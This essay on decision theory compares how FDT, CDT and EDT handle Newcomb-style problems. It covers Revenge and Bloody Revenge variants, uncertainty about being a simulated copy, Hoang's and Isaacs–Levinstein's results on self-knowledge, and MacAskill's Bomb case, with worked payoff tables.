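The post says that FDT fails in Revenge only if the copy believes it is in the original Newcomb problem. The second row of the table shows that this isn't quite right. Suppose that Newcomb's problem has a weight of 0.9 and Revenge has a weight of 0.1, and that every copy knows this. An FDT copy that hears the announcement takes one box, because one-boxing averages $900,100 and two-boxing averages $101,000. If the copy is inside Omicron's simulation, the agent outside gets $1,000, where a CDT agent would have got $1,001,000. The FDT agent does worse in that case because of bad luck, even though nobody was mistaken about the odds.

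The copy has a false belief only if it has the weights wrong, and the error does harm only if it changes the copy's choice. A copy that has never heard of Omicron and puts r at zero will one-box. If the true weight of Revenge is 0.1, the copy would one-box even if it knew that, so its ignorance costs nothing. If the true weights are 0.4 for Newcomb's problem and 0.6 for Revenge, one-boxing averages $400,600 and two-boxing averages $601,000, so the ignorance costs $200,400 a round.

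An agent can also err by being too suspicious. If she puts r at 0.9 when it is really 0.1, she two-boxes and averages $799,100 less than she could have, almost as much as the $800,100 she loses by putting r at 0.1 when it is really 0.9. Suspicion is therefore not a safe default here, just as it wasn't with the man who might be lying about two options.

### Large stakes in a problem she may never face

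The threshold is simple because all three problems have the same prizes. A comment under the post gives an example in which the prizes differ between problems. In "Mini Newcomb", the visible prize is $1 and the large prize is $1,000. In "Bloody Revenge", the prizes are $1,000,000 and $1,000,000,000, and the predictor awards the billion if the agent's copy takes both boxes in Mini Newcomb.

Taken alone, Mini Newcomb is Newcomb's problem with smaller prizes. An FDT agent one-boxes and gets $1,000 instead of $1. Now suppose that both problems exist and she cares equally about what happens in each. When she hears the announcement of Mini Newcomb, she reasons that one-boxing gains her an extra $999 if the announcement is genuine, but two-boxing gains the person outside an extra billion if she is a copy inside Bloody Revenge. So she takes both boxes, even though Mini Newcomb itself is unchanged.

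If her credence is b that the real problem is Bloody Revenge and 1 − b that it is Mini Newcomb, then one-boxing gains her 999 × (1 − b) dollars on average and gives up 1,000,000,000 × b. It is the better policy only if b is below about one in a million. At one in 100,000, she would give up $10,000 on average to gain about $999.

These figures assume that utility equals dollars. In Bloody Revenge she leaves with at least a million dollars whatever the copy does, and for most people a further billion would be worth much less than a million times as much as an extra $999. That would raise the threshold for b, perhaps a great deal, but would not remove it. Someone could also redesign the example with prizes that don't lose value this way.

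The commenter concludes that it makes no sense to ask for "the" answer to Mini Newcomb without first specifying which problems are involved and how much weight each gets, and giving all of that to the decision theory. This seems correct for an agent who thinks she might be in somebody's simulation for some other purpose. The usual verdict that FDT recommends one-boxing is still sound, but it assumes that nobody is using her answer for anything else, which textbook descriptions don't state.

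### Does an informed copy still predict anything?

The comment about Mini Newcomb was part of a reply to a reader who accepted that the person making the real choice should have full information, but doubted that her copy should have to have it too. The reader wondered how the copy could know that it wasn't facing Newcomb's problem for real. Telling it about Revenge looks much like telling it that it is a simulation. A copy that knows this may behave differently from the agent, which would make it useless to the predictor.

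The reply was that the copy needs to know only that it might be a copy, and how likely this is. The agent must be equally unsure whether she is the copy when she hears the same announcement. If either could tell which she was, the two would have different information, and the predictor could no longer rely on the copy's answer to predict the agent's.

This answers the worry about usefulness as long as the agent considers both Newcomb's problem and Revenge possible. A copy that gives Revenge a probability of 0.1 will do what the agent would do if it heard the same words and had the same credence.

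The reader then correctly pointed out that such a copy still couldn't one-box when the real problem is Newcomb's and two-box when it is Revenge. To do that, it would have to know which problem the person outside was facing, and if it knew she was facing Revenge, it could infer that it was the simulation. An informed FDT agent therefore gets whatever the single best answer yields across both problems, rather than the best result in each, which is why the weights matter so much.

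The objection is stronger when Revenge is the only problem that exists, as the post assumes when it shows that informed FDT agents two-box. Any run of the procedure that is told "this is Newcomb's problem" can then be certain that it is a copy. It two-boxes, which correctly predicts how the agent would respond to those words, given what she knows. But Bentham's Bulldog imagined a predictor that finds out what she would do in a genuine Newcomb problem. For that, Omicron needs a copy that believes the announcement, and if there are no genuine Newcomb problems, that copy must be mistaken.

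A predictor can also learn which rule an agent follows without deceiving a copy of her. The post notes that people constantly reveal the rules they follow, sometimes in long blog posts. Suppose an agent has published an essay in favour of one-boxing, and Omicron reads it and leaves box B empty. She still leaves with $1,000, even though there is no copy and nobody has lied. When she wrote the essay, she didn't know that someone would one day pay people for being two-boxers. A ban on lying to copies would therefore not be enough to protect her. She needs to know how other people will use her answer, whether they get it from a simulation or from her blog.

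### A predictor that simulates somebody else

Information would not help in a similar-looking problem described in *Identity and quining in UDT*. The post is about updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT, and "quining" means that a program uses its own source code to find itself in the world. In the post's "anti-Newcomb problem", Omega fills box B by the usual rule but simulates what a UDT agent would do in the player's place, whoever the player is.

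A UDT player treats this like Newcomb's problem. She one-boxes, the simulated UDT agent does too, and she gets $1,000,000. A CDT player also finds the box full, because the simulated UDT agent one-boxes, but he takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. The gap is only $1,000, compared with a million in Revenge, but true beliefs would not close it, because if the UDT player tried to take the extra $1,000, the simulated agent would take it too and the box would be empty.

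The post takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the usual definition of UDT, since a UDT agent in this problem would rewrite herself as something else if she could. It proposes that an agent should identify herself by her source code and also by what built her, whether a programmer or an earlier version of herself. An agent who follows the revised theory has the same trouble when Omega simulates that theory, and she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The post defends this result on the grounds that the builder loses nothing by building such an agent, because she knows Omega will leave the box empty whichever agent she builds.

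A commenter replied that the agent could have one-boxed and collected the million. He added that for any decision procedure, Omega can construct a problem that defeats it, so it is no use demanding one that never loses. Another commenter said that failing such a problem is a defect only if some rival procedure has no comparable problem that defeats it. The post's answer was that a theory might still be best over some reasonable class of problems, such as those where the payoff depends only on the player's decisions.

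Revenge is less troubling than this in one way, because the box depends on the player's own answer. She can change that answer if she learns in time that it will count against her.

### Why an AI should trust its prior

The reader who objected to informing the copies also asked why AI systems should assume that their priors over problems are accurate. By then, they had accepted that no decision theory can do well against arbitrary simulations unless something limits which problems are likely. They concluded that there isn't much point in trying to solve decision theory if it can't be solved without assuming an accurate prior.

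That conclusion is too strong where the stakes are similar. The agent only needs a prior that falls on the right side of the threshold, even if it is inaccurate. If Newcomb's problem is really ten times as likely as Revenge, she can overestimate the relative chance of Revenge by a factor of nine and still give the better answer.

Even if she gave up on priors, she would still have to take one box or two when she hears the announcement. Two-boxing has the better policy average only if Revenge outweighs the other two problems. An agent who always two-boxes because she distrusts her estimates is therefore acting as though she had estimated r to be high.

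With stakes like those of Bloody Revenge, the reader's worry is much harder to answer. The right choice depends on whether a probability is above or below one in a million, and nobody can estimate the frequency of imaginary-sounding predictors that precisely. The person who runs the simulations can also choose both the prizes and how often to lie. Someone who controls an AI system can run it as many times as she likes and tell each run whatever she wants, so the system's prior over problems would have to include a guess about what she is trying to achieve.

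## Mistakes about oneself: being the simulated copy, and one's own way of deciding

Omicron deceived its copy about the rules of the game, but an agent who knows the rules can still be wrong about herself. She may misjudge whether she is the real player or the copy, or which other processes decide as she does. She may also not know exactly what she believes and wants.

### A credence of one in a thousand

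Under CDT, an agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because nothing she does can affect what is in box B. But if the predictor works by simulating her, the simulated copy's choice determines whether B is full. A copy good enough to predict her might also have her thoughts, including the thought that she is the real player. So perhaps she should give some credence to being the copy. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) credit this idea to several earlier writers and examine to what extent it can justify a CDT agent in following the policy that was best in advance.

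Let p be her credence that she is the copy, and suppose she wants the real agent to have more money whether or not she is the copy. If she is the copy, one-boxing makes the real agent $1,000,000 richer. If she is the real agent, it makes her $1,000 poorer. One-boxing is therefore better when p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000, or p > 1/1001.

| Credence in being the copy | Lead of one-boxing under CDT |
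|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 |
| 1/1001 | $0 |
| 1% | $9,010 |
| 25% | $249,250 |
| 50% | $499,500 |

To go on two-boxing, she has to be more than 99.9% sure that she is not the copy.

If the agent knows that there is exactly one copy, it seems natural to set p, her credence that she is the copy, at one half. The right value is less clear when there may be no copy. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a coin. On heads it fills B at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills B according to the simulated choice, so it is right 75% of the time. "Halfers" think that facing the boxes gives her no evidence about the coin. They leave tails at one half and divide that equally between the real agent and the copy, so p is 1/4. "Thirders" give equal credence to each position she could be in, one on heads and two on tails, so p is 1/3. She one-boxes on either view.

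The two views can lead to different choices only near the threshold. Suppose she thinks the predictor simulates her with probability s and otherwise reads a gene. A thirder's p is s/(1 + s), so he one-boxes when s is above 1 in 1,000. A halfer's p is s/2, so he one-boxes only when s is above about 1 in 500. Someone choosing a policy in advance would use the thirder's threshold, because one-boxing always gives up the $1,000 and gains the million with probability s.

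### What a mistake about her place costs

Suppose the predictor simulates her perfectly and she rules out being the copy. She takes both boxes, as does the copy, and leaves with $1,000, whereas a one-boxer would have left with $1,000,000. Her belief is true, because she is the real player, but the copy rules out being a copy on the same grounds and is wrong. The copy's false belief costs her $999,000.

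An agent can also make the opposite mistake and suspect that she may be a simulated copy when the predictor only reads a gene and simulates no one. She then takes one box and forgoes only $1,000.

The predictor's track record may help her tell which kind she faces. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that a predictor could use ordinary statistical patterns to become accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. He thinks only a simulation of the participant's thoughts could make it almost perfect. He concludes that a CDT agent should two-box against the statistical predictor and one-box against the simulator.

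If Neal is right, a success rate of 70% suggests that the predictor uses statistics, and a rate of 99.99% suggests that it uses simulation. But a record of 70% doesn't by itself justify two-boxing. A poor simulation could also be right 70% of the time, and one-boxers would then get about $400,000 more on average than two-boxers. A thirder should therefore still one-box if she thinks the chance of such a simulation is more than about 1 in 400. Neal also says that simulating a person's thoughts is beyond present technology and perhaps beyond any, which could justify her being confident enough to two-box.

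### "I know I'm not the simulation"

Defenders of FDT sometimes say that you might be the simulated copy, to make their theory's recommendations look less strange. Bentham's Bulldog replies that he knows he is not a simulated algorithm, because he is conscious and we can stipulate that the simulation isn't.

This works if consciousness is evidence that only the real player has. Neal takes the opposite view of the simulator because he assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. If functionalism is true, an accurate simulation of someone's thoughts would be conscious and couldn't tell that it was a simulation. An agent doesn't have to accept functionalism for it to affect what she should do. If she is a thirder and gives it a credence above 1 in 1,000, CDT recommends taking one box. A philosopher can stipulate that functionalism is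 false in an example, but a real agent would need very strong grounds to be that sure it is false.

Even if the agent is right that he is not the simulation, the predictor will still leave the box empty, because an unconscious simulation that reproduces his reasoning will also produce the sentence "I am conscious, so I am not the simulation" and then take both boxes. A causal theorist can accept this, since he never claimed that his reasoning would lead the predictor to fill the box.

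Bentham's Bulldog also points out that decision theorists usually assume self-interest, and that if he were the simulation, he would care about himself and not about the man outside. A selfish copy that gets nothing either way gains nothing by one-boxing, and a selfish real agent loses $1,000 by it, so CDT recommends taking both boxes at any p below 1. Better information wouldn't change this, because the result depends on what the agent wants. A little concern for the real agent would reverse it, though. At even odds, a copy that values the real agent's money a thousandth as much as its own would be indifferent, and if it cared any more than that, CDT would recommend one-boxing.

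### Why the doubt cannot rescue CDT everywhere

In some problems with the same structure, no amount of uncertainty about which copy she is changes a CDT agent's choice. Suppose two identical computer programs run in identical surroundings. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000, and each wants money only for itself. They are bound to choose alike, so either both get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000. Even if a program that follows CDT has no idea which of the two it is, it keeps the $1,000, because doing so leaves it $1,000 better off in either case. A defence of CDT that relies on such uncertainty will not satisfy anyone who thinks this choice is plainly wrong.

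The choices can also remain connected when an agent has no doubt about which one she is. If one twin wears a red hat and the other a blue hat, each can see which one she is, but they may still reason so similarly that they nearly always choose alike. Similarly, a predictor might work out an agent's answer without running a simulation that she could mistake herself for.

Cooper and colleagues try to extend the idea to cases without literal simulations. In one example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to choose twice and forgets the first occasion before the second. If Dorothea cooperates with probability x, Theodora cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2x² − (4/3)x³. Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and copied the majority's choice with probability 5/6. Over the two occasions, there would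 be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea has credence 1/7 that she is the real one. CDT then permits the policy she would have chosen in advance, provided that the simulated Dorotheas care about the real one's sentence.

Theodora need not be running any simulations, so Dorothea's credence of 6/7 that she is a simulation is badly wrong if taken literally, even though it helps her. Cooper and colleagues suggest that if an agent believes something will act exactly as she does, perhaps she should treat it as a copy of herself, however it works. Readers who find that too convenient can treat the credence as a calculating device, but then it no longer describes what Dorothea believes about her situation.

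### Do CDT and FDT then agree?

In the standard cases, a CDT agent with these doubts chooses as an FDT agent does. Both one-box if they know that the predictor simulates them and two-box if they know that it reads a gene. Cooper and colleagues also prove more generally that, under certain conditions, CDT permits any policy that would have been best in advance, provided the agent divides her credence among her possible places as a thirder would. These results do not show that CDT and FDT always agree.

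CDT may permit bad policies as well as good ones. Suppose the predictor runs two copies of the agent and fills B only if both take one box. If a CDT agent expects every other run of herself to one-box, she can help fill the box by doing the same. If she expects the others to two-box, her one-boxing can't fill it and may lose her $1,000, so she two-boxes. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, so a CDT agent who expects to two-box can be right about what she will do and still leave with only $1,000. An FDT agent considers all the runs together and one-boxes.

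Cooper and colleagues also judge policies in advance by EDT's standard. This standard favours one-boxing even when the predictor reads a gene, a case in which an FDT agent would two-box. They also find cases where another party's behaviour jumps abruptly as the agent's probabilities change, and where no reasonable way of assigning credences to the places she might be in always makes CDT compatible with the best policy.

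The two theories also recommend one-boxing for different reasons. Under FDT, the agent supposes that she fixes both the copy's choice and her own, so one-boxing comes out $999,000 ahead. Under CDT, she affects only one of the two choices and doesn't know which, so if she is equally likely to be the copy or the original, one-boxing comes out ahead by half that amount.

### Misjudging what depends on her procedure

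An FDT agent can decide without knowing which run of her procedure she is, but she needs a belief about which other processes run it, and that belief can be false. If she mistakes a 99% accurate simulation for a gene test, she averages $11,000, as before, the same as a CDT agent who never suspects that she is a copy. The table compares her with a CDT agent who is otherwise open to being a copy and cares about the real agent's money.

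| The predictor's method | The agent's belief | CDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | It reads a gene | Averages $11,000 | Averages $11,000 |
| Simulation | It simulates me, but I am certainly not the copy | Averages $11,000 | Averages $990,000 |
| Gene test | It simulates me | Forgoes $1,000 | Forgoes $1,000 |

They differ only in the second row. FDT protects an agent from the effects of mistakes about where she is, but not about the predictor's method.

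An FDT agent makes the expensive mistake of taking both boxes only if she is very confident that the predictor isn't simulating her. She takes one box as soon as her credence in the simulation is above 1/980, which is also the threshold for an EDT agent who is unsure whether she faces a 99% accurate predictor or a coin-tosser. An FDT agent who thinks that her predictor is probably reading a gene, but allows a 1% chance of a simulation, will therefore still take one box.

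This assumes that the predictor uses either a simulation or a gene test. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill considers cases in between. Suppose some physical condition both inclines people to one-box and causes money to appear in box B. An FDT agent treats this as a mere correlation and takes both boxes. Now suppose instead that somebody examines the condition, infers that the agent will one-box, and puts the money in B. FDT's defenders would presumably call this a prediction and recommend taking one box, although little has changed. If we gradually make the physical process more like a person making a prediction, at some point a tiny change must reverse the recommendation.

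A reversal isn't absurd in itself. EDT's recommendation also reverses when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, but the two options are almost equally good at that point, so a small error about the accuracy costs almost nothing. An FDT agent could give the same defence if dependence came in degrees. MacAskill's objection is much more serious if a process either runs the agent's procedure or doesn't, because the value of one-boxing then jumps by nearly a million dollars at a point nobody knows how to locate.

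An agent could measure dependence by correlation, asking what she would expect other processes to do if she learned that her procedure returned "one box". Bentham's Bulldog replies that this would turn FDT into a version of EDT. It would recommend one-boxing against a gene reader, since learning that her procedure one-boxes is evidence that she lacks the two-boxing gene. Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't help. He imagines an algorithm that checks whether someone has a certain lesion and, if so, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. An agent who counted its output as depending on hers would refuse to smoke, which is the mistake FDT's defenders attribute to EDT.

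### Is there a fact about whether two algorithms are the same?

MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact that makes an FDT agent's belief about her predictor true or false. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The foreign calculator might work out the sum and then reverse its sign, in which case it runs a different algorithm. Or a minus sign might mean "positive" in that country, in which case the algorithm is the same and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks that there are just two physical processes here, and that whether they run the same algorithm is a matter of interpretation. The same would be true of a predictor's simulation, so whether FDT recommends taking one box would depend on an arbitrary choice of how to read the simulation's symbols.

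He adds that most accounts of computation are too permissive. On these accounts, a process runs an algorithm if its physical states can be matched with the algorithm's states, and there may be many such matchings. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's procedure, she would have to suppose that the economy changed along with her choice of boxes.

A reader commenting on Bentham's Bulldog's post replies that the philosopher David Chalmers has given a plausible account of when a physical system implements an algorithm. On this account, the system's parts must correspond to parts of the computation, and its causal workings must take it from each state to the right next state, including from states it never enters. An economy that matched someone's reasoning by accident would almost certainly fail this test, because it wouldn't have responded correctly to different inputs. The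 reader says that on Chalmers's account the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels.

The calculators are a weak example for FDT's purposes, because on both of MacAskill's readings the foreign display depends on the same sum. If 6288 + 1048 had a different answer, both displays would change, whether or not we call the algorithms identical. Similarly, a predictor that stored "one box" as "both" and switched it back before filling B would cause the agent no difficulty.

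Chalmers's account helps less with processes that resemble the agent's procedure without matching it. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether changing one person's algorithm would change his brother's, or whether changing Claude Opus 4.6's would change Claude Opus 4.7's. Most real predictors would also use a simplified model of the agent. A defender of FDT can answer that the predictor needs to reproduce only the few steps of reasoning that settle this choice, and that these may be the same in two otherwise different minds. That seems right for someone who calculates an expected value and acts on it, but much less clearly so for someone who wavers and finally goes with her mood.

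The predictor pays an FDT agent according to what its model of her does, regardless of how philosophers classify that model. If MacAskill's argument persuades her that the simulation doesn't run her procedure, and her copy is persuaded too, she will average $11,000. She can't simply avoid this by giving dependence a credence above 1/980, because if there is no fact about dependence, it is unclear what that credence would be about.

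### An agent who cannot foresee her own choice

Even an agent with an exact account of algorithms may not know what her own procedure will return. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) studies such agents by dividing a person, Alice, into Emma, who forms beliefs by the laws of probability, and Dan, who makes the decisions. Like an EDT agent, Emma prefers an act if the reward she expects, given that Dan does it, is at least as high as for any other act.

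Hoang assumes that Emma's knowledge of Dan is imperfect, meaning that she gives every option some positive probability. The comparison requires this assumption. If she were certain that Dan would take both boxes, her expectation for what happens if he takes one would be undefined, because conditional probability involves dividing by the probability of the condition, which would be zero.

Hoang's first theorem is that there is a decision problem with n options in which any such agent gives a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to making a choice that is bad by her own standards. In his proof, a predictor has the same data as Emma and knows her initial probabilities, and Emma is certain of this. The predictor can therefore calculate how likely she thinks Dan is to take each of n boxes. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is no greater than 1/n. The predictor puts a prize in the first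 such box and leaves the others empty.

Suppose there are three boxes, and Emma thinks Dan will take the first with probability 0.5, the second with 0.3 and the third with 0.2. The prize goes into the second box. Emma can work this out too, so she knows where the prize is and still expects Dan to miss it 70% of the time.

Asking Emma where the prize is would not help Dan. If she expected him to follow her advice, she would think he was likely to take the second box, and the predictor would have put the prize elsewhere. Correcting a false belief would not help either, since Emma may be right about the predictor, the prize and Dan's habits. The theorem therefore limits how well an agent can expect to choose even when her beliefs are true.

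The limit holds only where someone can make the rewards depend on the agent's uncertainty about herself. Hoang points out that it doesn't apply to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, because AIXI's environment cannot respond to its credences about its own choices. He also shows that the limit is only slightly lower if Emma is nearly, rather than completely, certain of the predictor's knowledge. He proves that a troublesome problem exists for each number of options, but not how often agents will meet one.

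### What this means for Newcomb's problem

Hoang's second theorem assumes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows everything Emma knows and possibly more. It estimates the probability ω that Alice will one-box, then fills B with that probability. Let p now be Emma's probability that Dan will one-box, and let σ² be the variance of ω, which measures how far she expects the predictor's estimate to differ from hers. She and the predictor start from the same probabilities, so she would adopt its estimate if she heard it. The average of ω must therefore be p.

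If Dan takes one box, that is evidence that ω was high, and the probability that B is full rises to p + σ²/p. If he takes both, it falls to p − σ²/(1 − p). With a small prize r and a large prize R, Emma prefers one-boxing when

r/R ≤ σ²/(p(1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the share of her uncertainty about Dan that she expects the predictor to have resolved. With the usual prizes, a share of one thousandth is enough.

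Suppose Emma thinks Dan is equally likely to take one box or two, and that the predictor's estimate is equally likely to be 40% or 60%. Then σ² is 0.01 and the predictor has resolved 4% of her uncertainty. B is full with probability 0.52 if Dan one-boxes and 0.48 if he two-boxes. One-boxing is worth $520,000 to her and two-boxing $481,000, so one-boxing is $39,000 better even with this rather poor predictor.

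If she thinks the predictor knows no more about Dan than she does, σ² is zero and she prefers both boxes. Her preference therefore depends on how well she thinks she knows herself compared with how well she thinks the predictor knows her. If Dan acts on her preference, underrating the predictor can cost nearly a million dollars and overrating it can cost $1,000, about the same as the earlier mistakes about accuracy.

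More self-knowledge can hurt an agent here. An EDT agent who learned everything the predictor knew about her would no longer see her choice as evidence about what is in box B. She would take both boxes, and a predictor that foresaw this would leave B empty. Hoang expects the same pattern in the more realistic case where the agent and the predictor each know things the other doesn't, but his proof doesn't cover it.

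### Unsure of one's own credences and options

Hoang's Emma doesn't know what Dan will do, but she does know her own probabilities. In *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein argue that people often don't know theirs. They call a condition luminous if a person can know that it holds whenever it does. They point out that nobody can feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358, and that people can also be mistaken about their wants and abilities. In one example, John reaches for $100 on the pavement, not knowing that picking it up isn't one of his options. His back gives out and he spends three days in hospital.

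An agent who is unsure of her own credences can accept a bet that she is bound to lose. Suppose Jane has a credence of 1/2 that it will rain, but is only 50% sure that this is her credence. Somebody offers her a bet that pays $2 if her credence in rain is not 1/2 and costs her $1 if it is. She accepts because her expected gain is 50 cents. She is certain to lose because her credence is in fact 1/2, whereas she might win a bet on the rain itself with the same credences.

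In another example, Jane loses money whatever her credences turn out to be. Her credence in rain is either 0.6 ("high") or 0.4 ("low"), and she thinks each equally likely. She can buy two bets for 25 cents each. The first pays $1 if it rains and her credence is low, and the second pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is high.

| Her actual credence in rain | Value she puts on the first bet | Value she puts on the second bet | What she buys | Result |
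|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.6) | 30 cents | 20 cents | The first | Loses 25 cents |
| Low (0.4) | 20 cents | 30 cents | The second | Loses 25 cents |

She always buys the bet her own credence prevents her from winning. Her probabilities are consistent and she doesn't confidently believe anything false, but she doesn't know what her probabilities are.

Isaacs and Levinstein propose "self-confident" versions of CDT and EDT to prevent such losses. These versions evaluate each act by the agent's credences conditional on her actual credences, utilities and options, whether or not she knows what those are. If Jane's credence is high, they give no weight to the possibility that it is low, and she declines the first bet. Applying them requires no outside information, because a decision theory already takes the agent's credences, utilities and options as input.

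The self-confident version of EDT also differs from ordinary EDT when an act is evidence of something bad that it doesn't cause. Susan would like to smoke a Camel cigarette but doesn't know whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros. She is confident that one of these preferences tends to go with a condition that causes cancer. In fact she prefers Camels, and she thinks, but isn't sure, that Camel lovers are the ones at risk. Under ordinary EDT she should refuse the Camel, because smoking it would suggest that she has the dangerous preference. The self-confident version takes her actual preference as given, so smoking provides no further evidence about the condition and she should smoke. Susan can work this out without knowing which brand she prefers, because the answer is the same either way.

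The obvious objection is that people can't follow advice that depends on facts hidden from them. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that a self-confident agent would bet her life to win a nickel that her credences are exactly what they are, perhaps while expecting to die. They answer that ordinary theories have the same problem, since someone who doesn't know her credence in rain can't tell whether ordinary decision theory recommends an even bet on it. This is fair, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of theory are equally hard to follow in most everyday choices, where a rough idea of one's credences is enough.

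Their proposal is more convincing for someone designing an agent. They imagine a robot that can never be certain of its own credences, but whose builder can choose how it turns those credences into acts. A self-confident rule would give the robot some of the benefits of self-knowledge, which its builder can't provide directly. The robot could not use the rule to find out whether it is a copy inside a simulation, because a faithful copy has the same credences and utilities as the original and, as far as either can tell, the same options.

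## The Bomb case: a false belief or an unlikely truth

William MacAskill's first objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is a case called Bomb. In it, an agent has true beliefs about herself, her predictor and her payoffs, and FDT recommends an option that will burn her to death.

In the Bomb case, an agent must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to predict which box she would take. He put a bomb in Left if he expected her to take Right, and put nothing in Left if he expected her to take Left. He is wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions. He left her a note saying that he expected her to take Right and therefore put a bomb in Left.

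| | He expected Right (bomb in Left) | He expected Left (no bomb) |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Burns to death | Pays nothing |
| Take Right | Pays $100 | Pays $100 |

The agent is the last person in the universe and nobody will ever predict her again, so she can't gain a useful reputation by taking Left.

Under CDT she takes Right, because her choice can't remove the bomb. Under EDT she also takes Right, because she already knows about the bomb, so taking Left would be evidence that she is about to die. Under FDT she takes Left, because she supposes that her procedure returns "Left" both now and in the simulation. The predictor would then almost certainly have put no bomb in Left, and she would have saved $100.

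MacAskill says this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If someone is certain what state the world is in and what she would get from each act, she should choose the act with the highest utility. One might object that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill answers that a person is certain of whatever is part of her evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

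### The agent has made no mistake

FDT's defenders can't blame this result on a false belief. The agent correctly believes that the predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times and that there is a bomb in Left. If she takes Left, hers is the rare case in which he predicted wrongly.

The blackmail victim who refused to pay was in the same position, but her blackmailer misjudged people like her 0.09% of the time. The predictor in Bomb errs far less often. An agent whose policy is to take Left could have faced it once a second since the Big Bang and had less than a one in two million chance of ever encountering a bomb.

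### Left-takers almost never meet the bomb

In *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), the blogger Heighn accepts that FDT recommends Left and argues that this is correct, because people who would take Left almost never find a bomb there and so keep both their lives and their $100. Heighn quotes the commenter Vaniver, who compares MacAskill's argument to calling passengers morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. In a comment on MacAskill's post, the researcher Abram Demski compares the argument to a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds and then complains that the bet was irrational.

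Bentham's Bulldog replies that the bomb is in the box, and that it doesn't matter how rarely this happens. The passengers and the gambler chose before they knew the outcome, but this agent already knows what Left will do to her. If she takes Left, she is more like a passenger who sees from the gate that a wing has come off and boards anyway because flying is usually safe.

A defender can answer that being ready to take Left keeps bombs out of the box, while refusing to board has no effect on whether planes have wings. Vaniver gives an example with lower stakes. A predictor offers a bet on a fair coin, paying the agent $2 if she wins and asking her for $1 if she loses. Either side can back out after the flip, and the predictor pays only if he expects that she would have paid had she lost. Someone who pays her losses gains 50 cents a bet on average. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs backs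 out whenever she loses, so the predictor never pays her.

Critics can accept these figures. Schwarz discusses a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. He says taking both is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, although nearly everyone who irrationally takes one leaves with a million. MacAskill likewise thinks a causal theorist can recommend becoming the sort of person who keeps such bargains and still hold that each act of keeping one is a mistake.

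Bentham's Bulldog has another example, in which the rarity defence isn't available. Everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes the agent only if he expects that, thirty years after waking, she will painfully cut off her own leg for no further benefit. Under FDT she should cut it off, provided that being awake is worth enough to her. The predictor has made no error here, and nearly everyone with this policy wakes up and has to cut off a leg, so a defender of FDT can't say that the policy rarely leads to this harm. The defender has to say that cutting off the leg is right because of the benefit the policy has already brought. If that argument is good, it also covers Bomb, where rarity only lowers the policy's expected harm.

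### What the agent would have chosen in advance

Demski judges a policy by its expected utility under the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent observes anything, and his version of the argument does not rely on rarity. He also thinks a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it. If there is no predictor, and someone puts a bomb in Left and charges $100 for Right, an FDT agent pays the $100. A CDT or EDT agent who is certain of the bomb treats this problem the same as the one with a predictor.

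MacAskill objects that prior probabilities are a poor guide. Suppose he used to think that he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. By his prior he should order avocado, which is absurd. Demski replies that a policy can give a different answer for each thing the agent might learn. Even by the prior, the best policy is to order hummus after learning that one prefers it. Nothing in this case depends on a prediction of the order, so the policy gives the same result as ordinary learning. In Bomb the results differ, because how the agent would respond to a bomb affects whether there is one.

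*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) offers critics of FDT a way to accept its policy without calling the act rational. Nearly everyone agrees that binding oneself in advance can be beneficial, so the post suggests treating FDT as a theory of which commitments to make and keep, including some that require irrational acts later. On this reading, the agent takes Left out of loyalty to her earlier self. But she may never have made such a commitment. In the discussion of MacAskill's post, one commenter argued that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. Another answered that if she didn't bind herself, it is rational for her to take Right.

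A commenter under Heighn's defence thinks that the two sides are reading different problems. Most readers assume that the situation is really happening. People used to FDT take the question to be how an agent would respond if she saw a bomb, where her response helps to settle whether anyone ever sees one. A critic in the same thread replied that if something is happening to him, then it is real. (Some defenders would add that she may be the simulated copy, for whom the fire costs nothing.)

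### How often the predictor can be wrong

Suppose that the agent would pay up to V dollars to avoid burning to death. Let e be the probability that the predictor wrongly expects Right from someone whose policy is to take Left. That policy costs e × V dollars on average. The policy of taking Right whenever there is a bomb costs slightly less than $100 on average, because the predictor occasionally leaves Left empty by mistake and the agent can then take it for free. Left is therefore the better policy when e is below about 100/V.

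If V is $10 million, the threshold is one in 100,000.

| True error rate for Left-takers | Average cost of the Left policy | Average cost of the Right policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion trillion | Almost nothing | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | $100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $100 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $99 |

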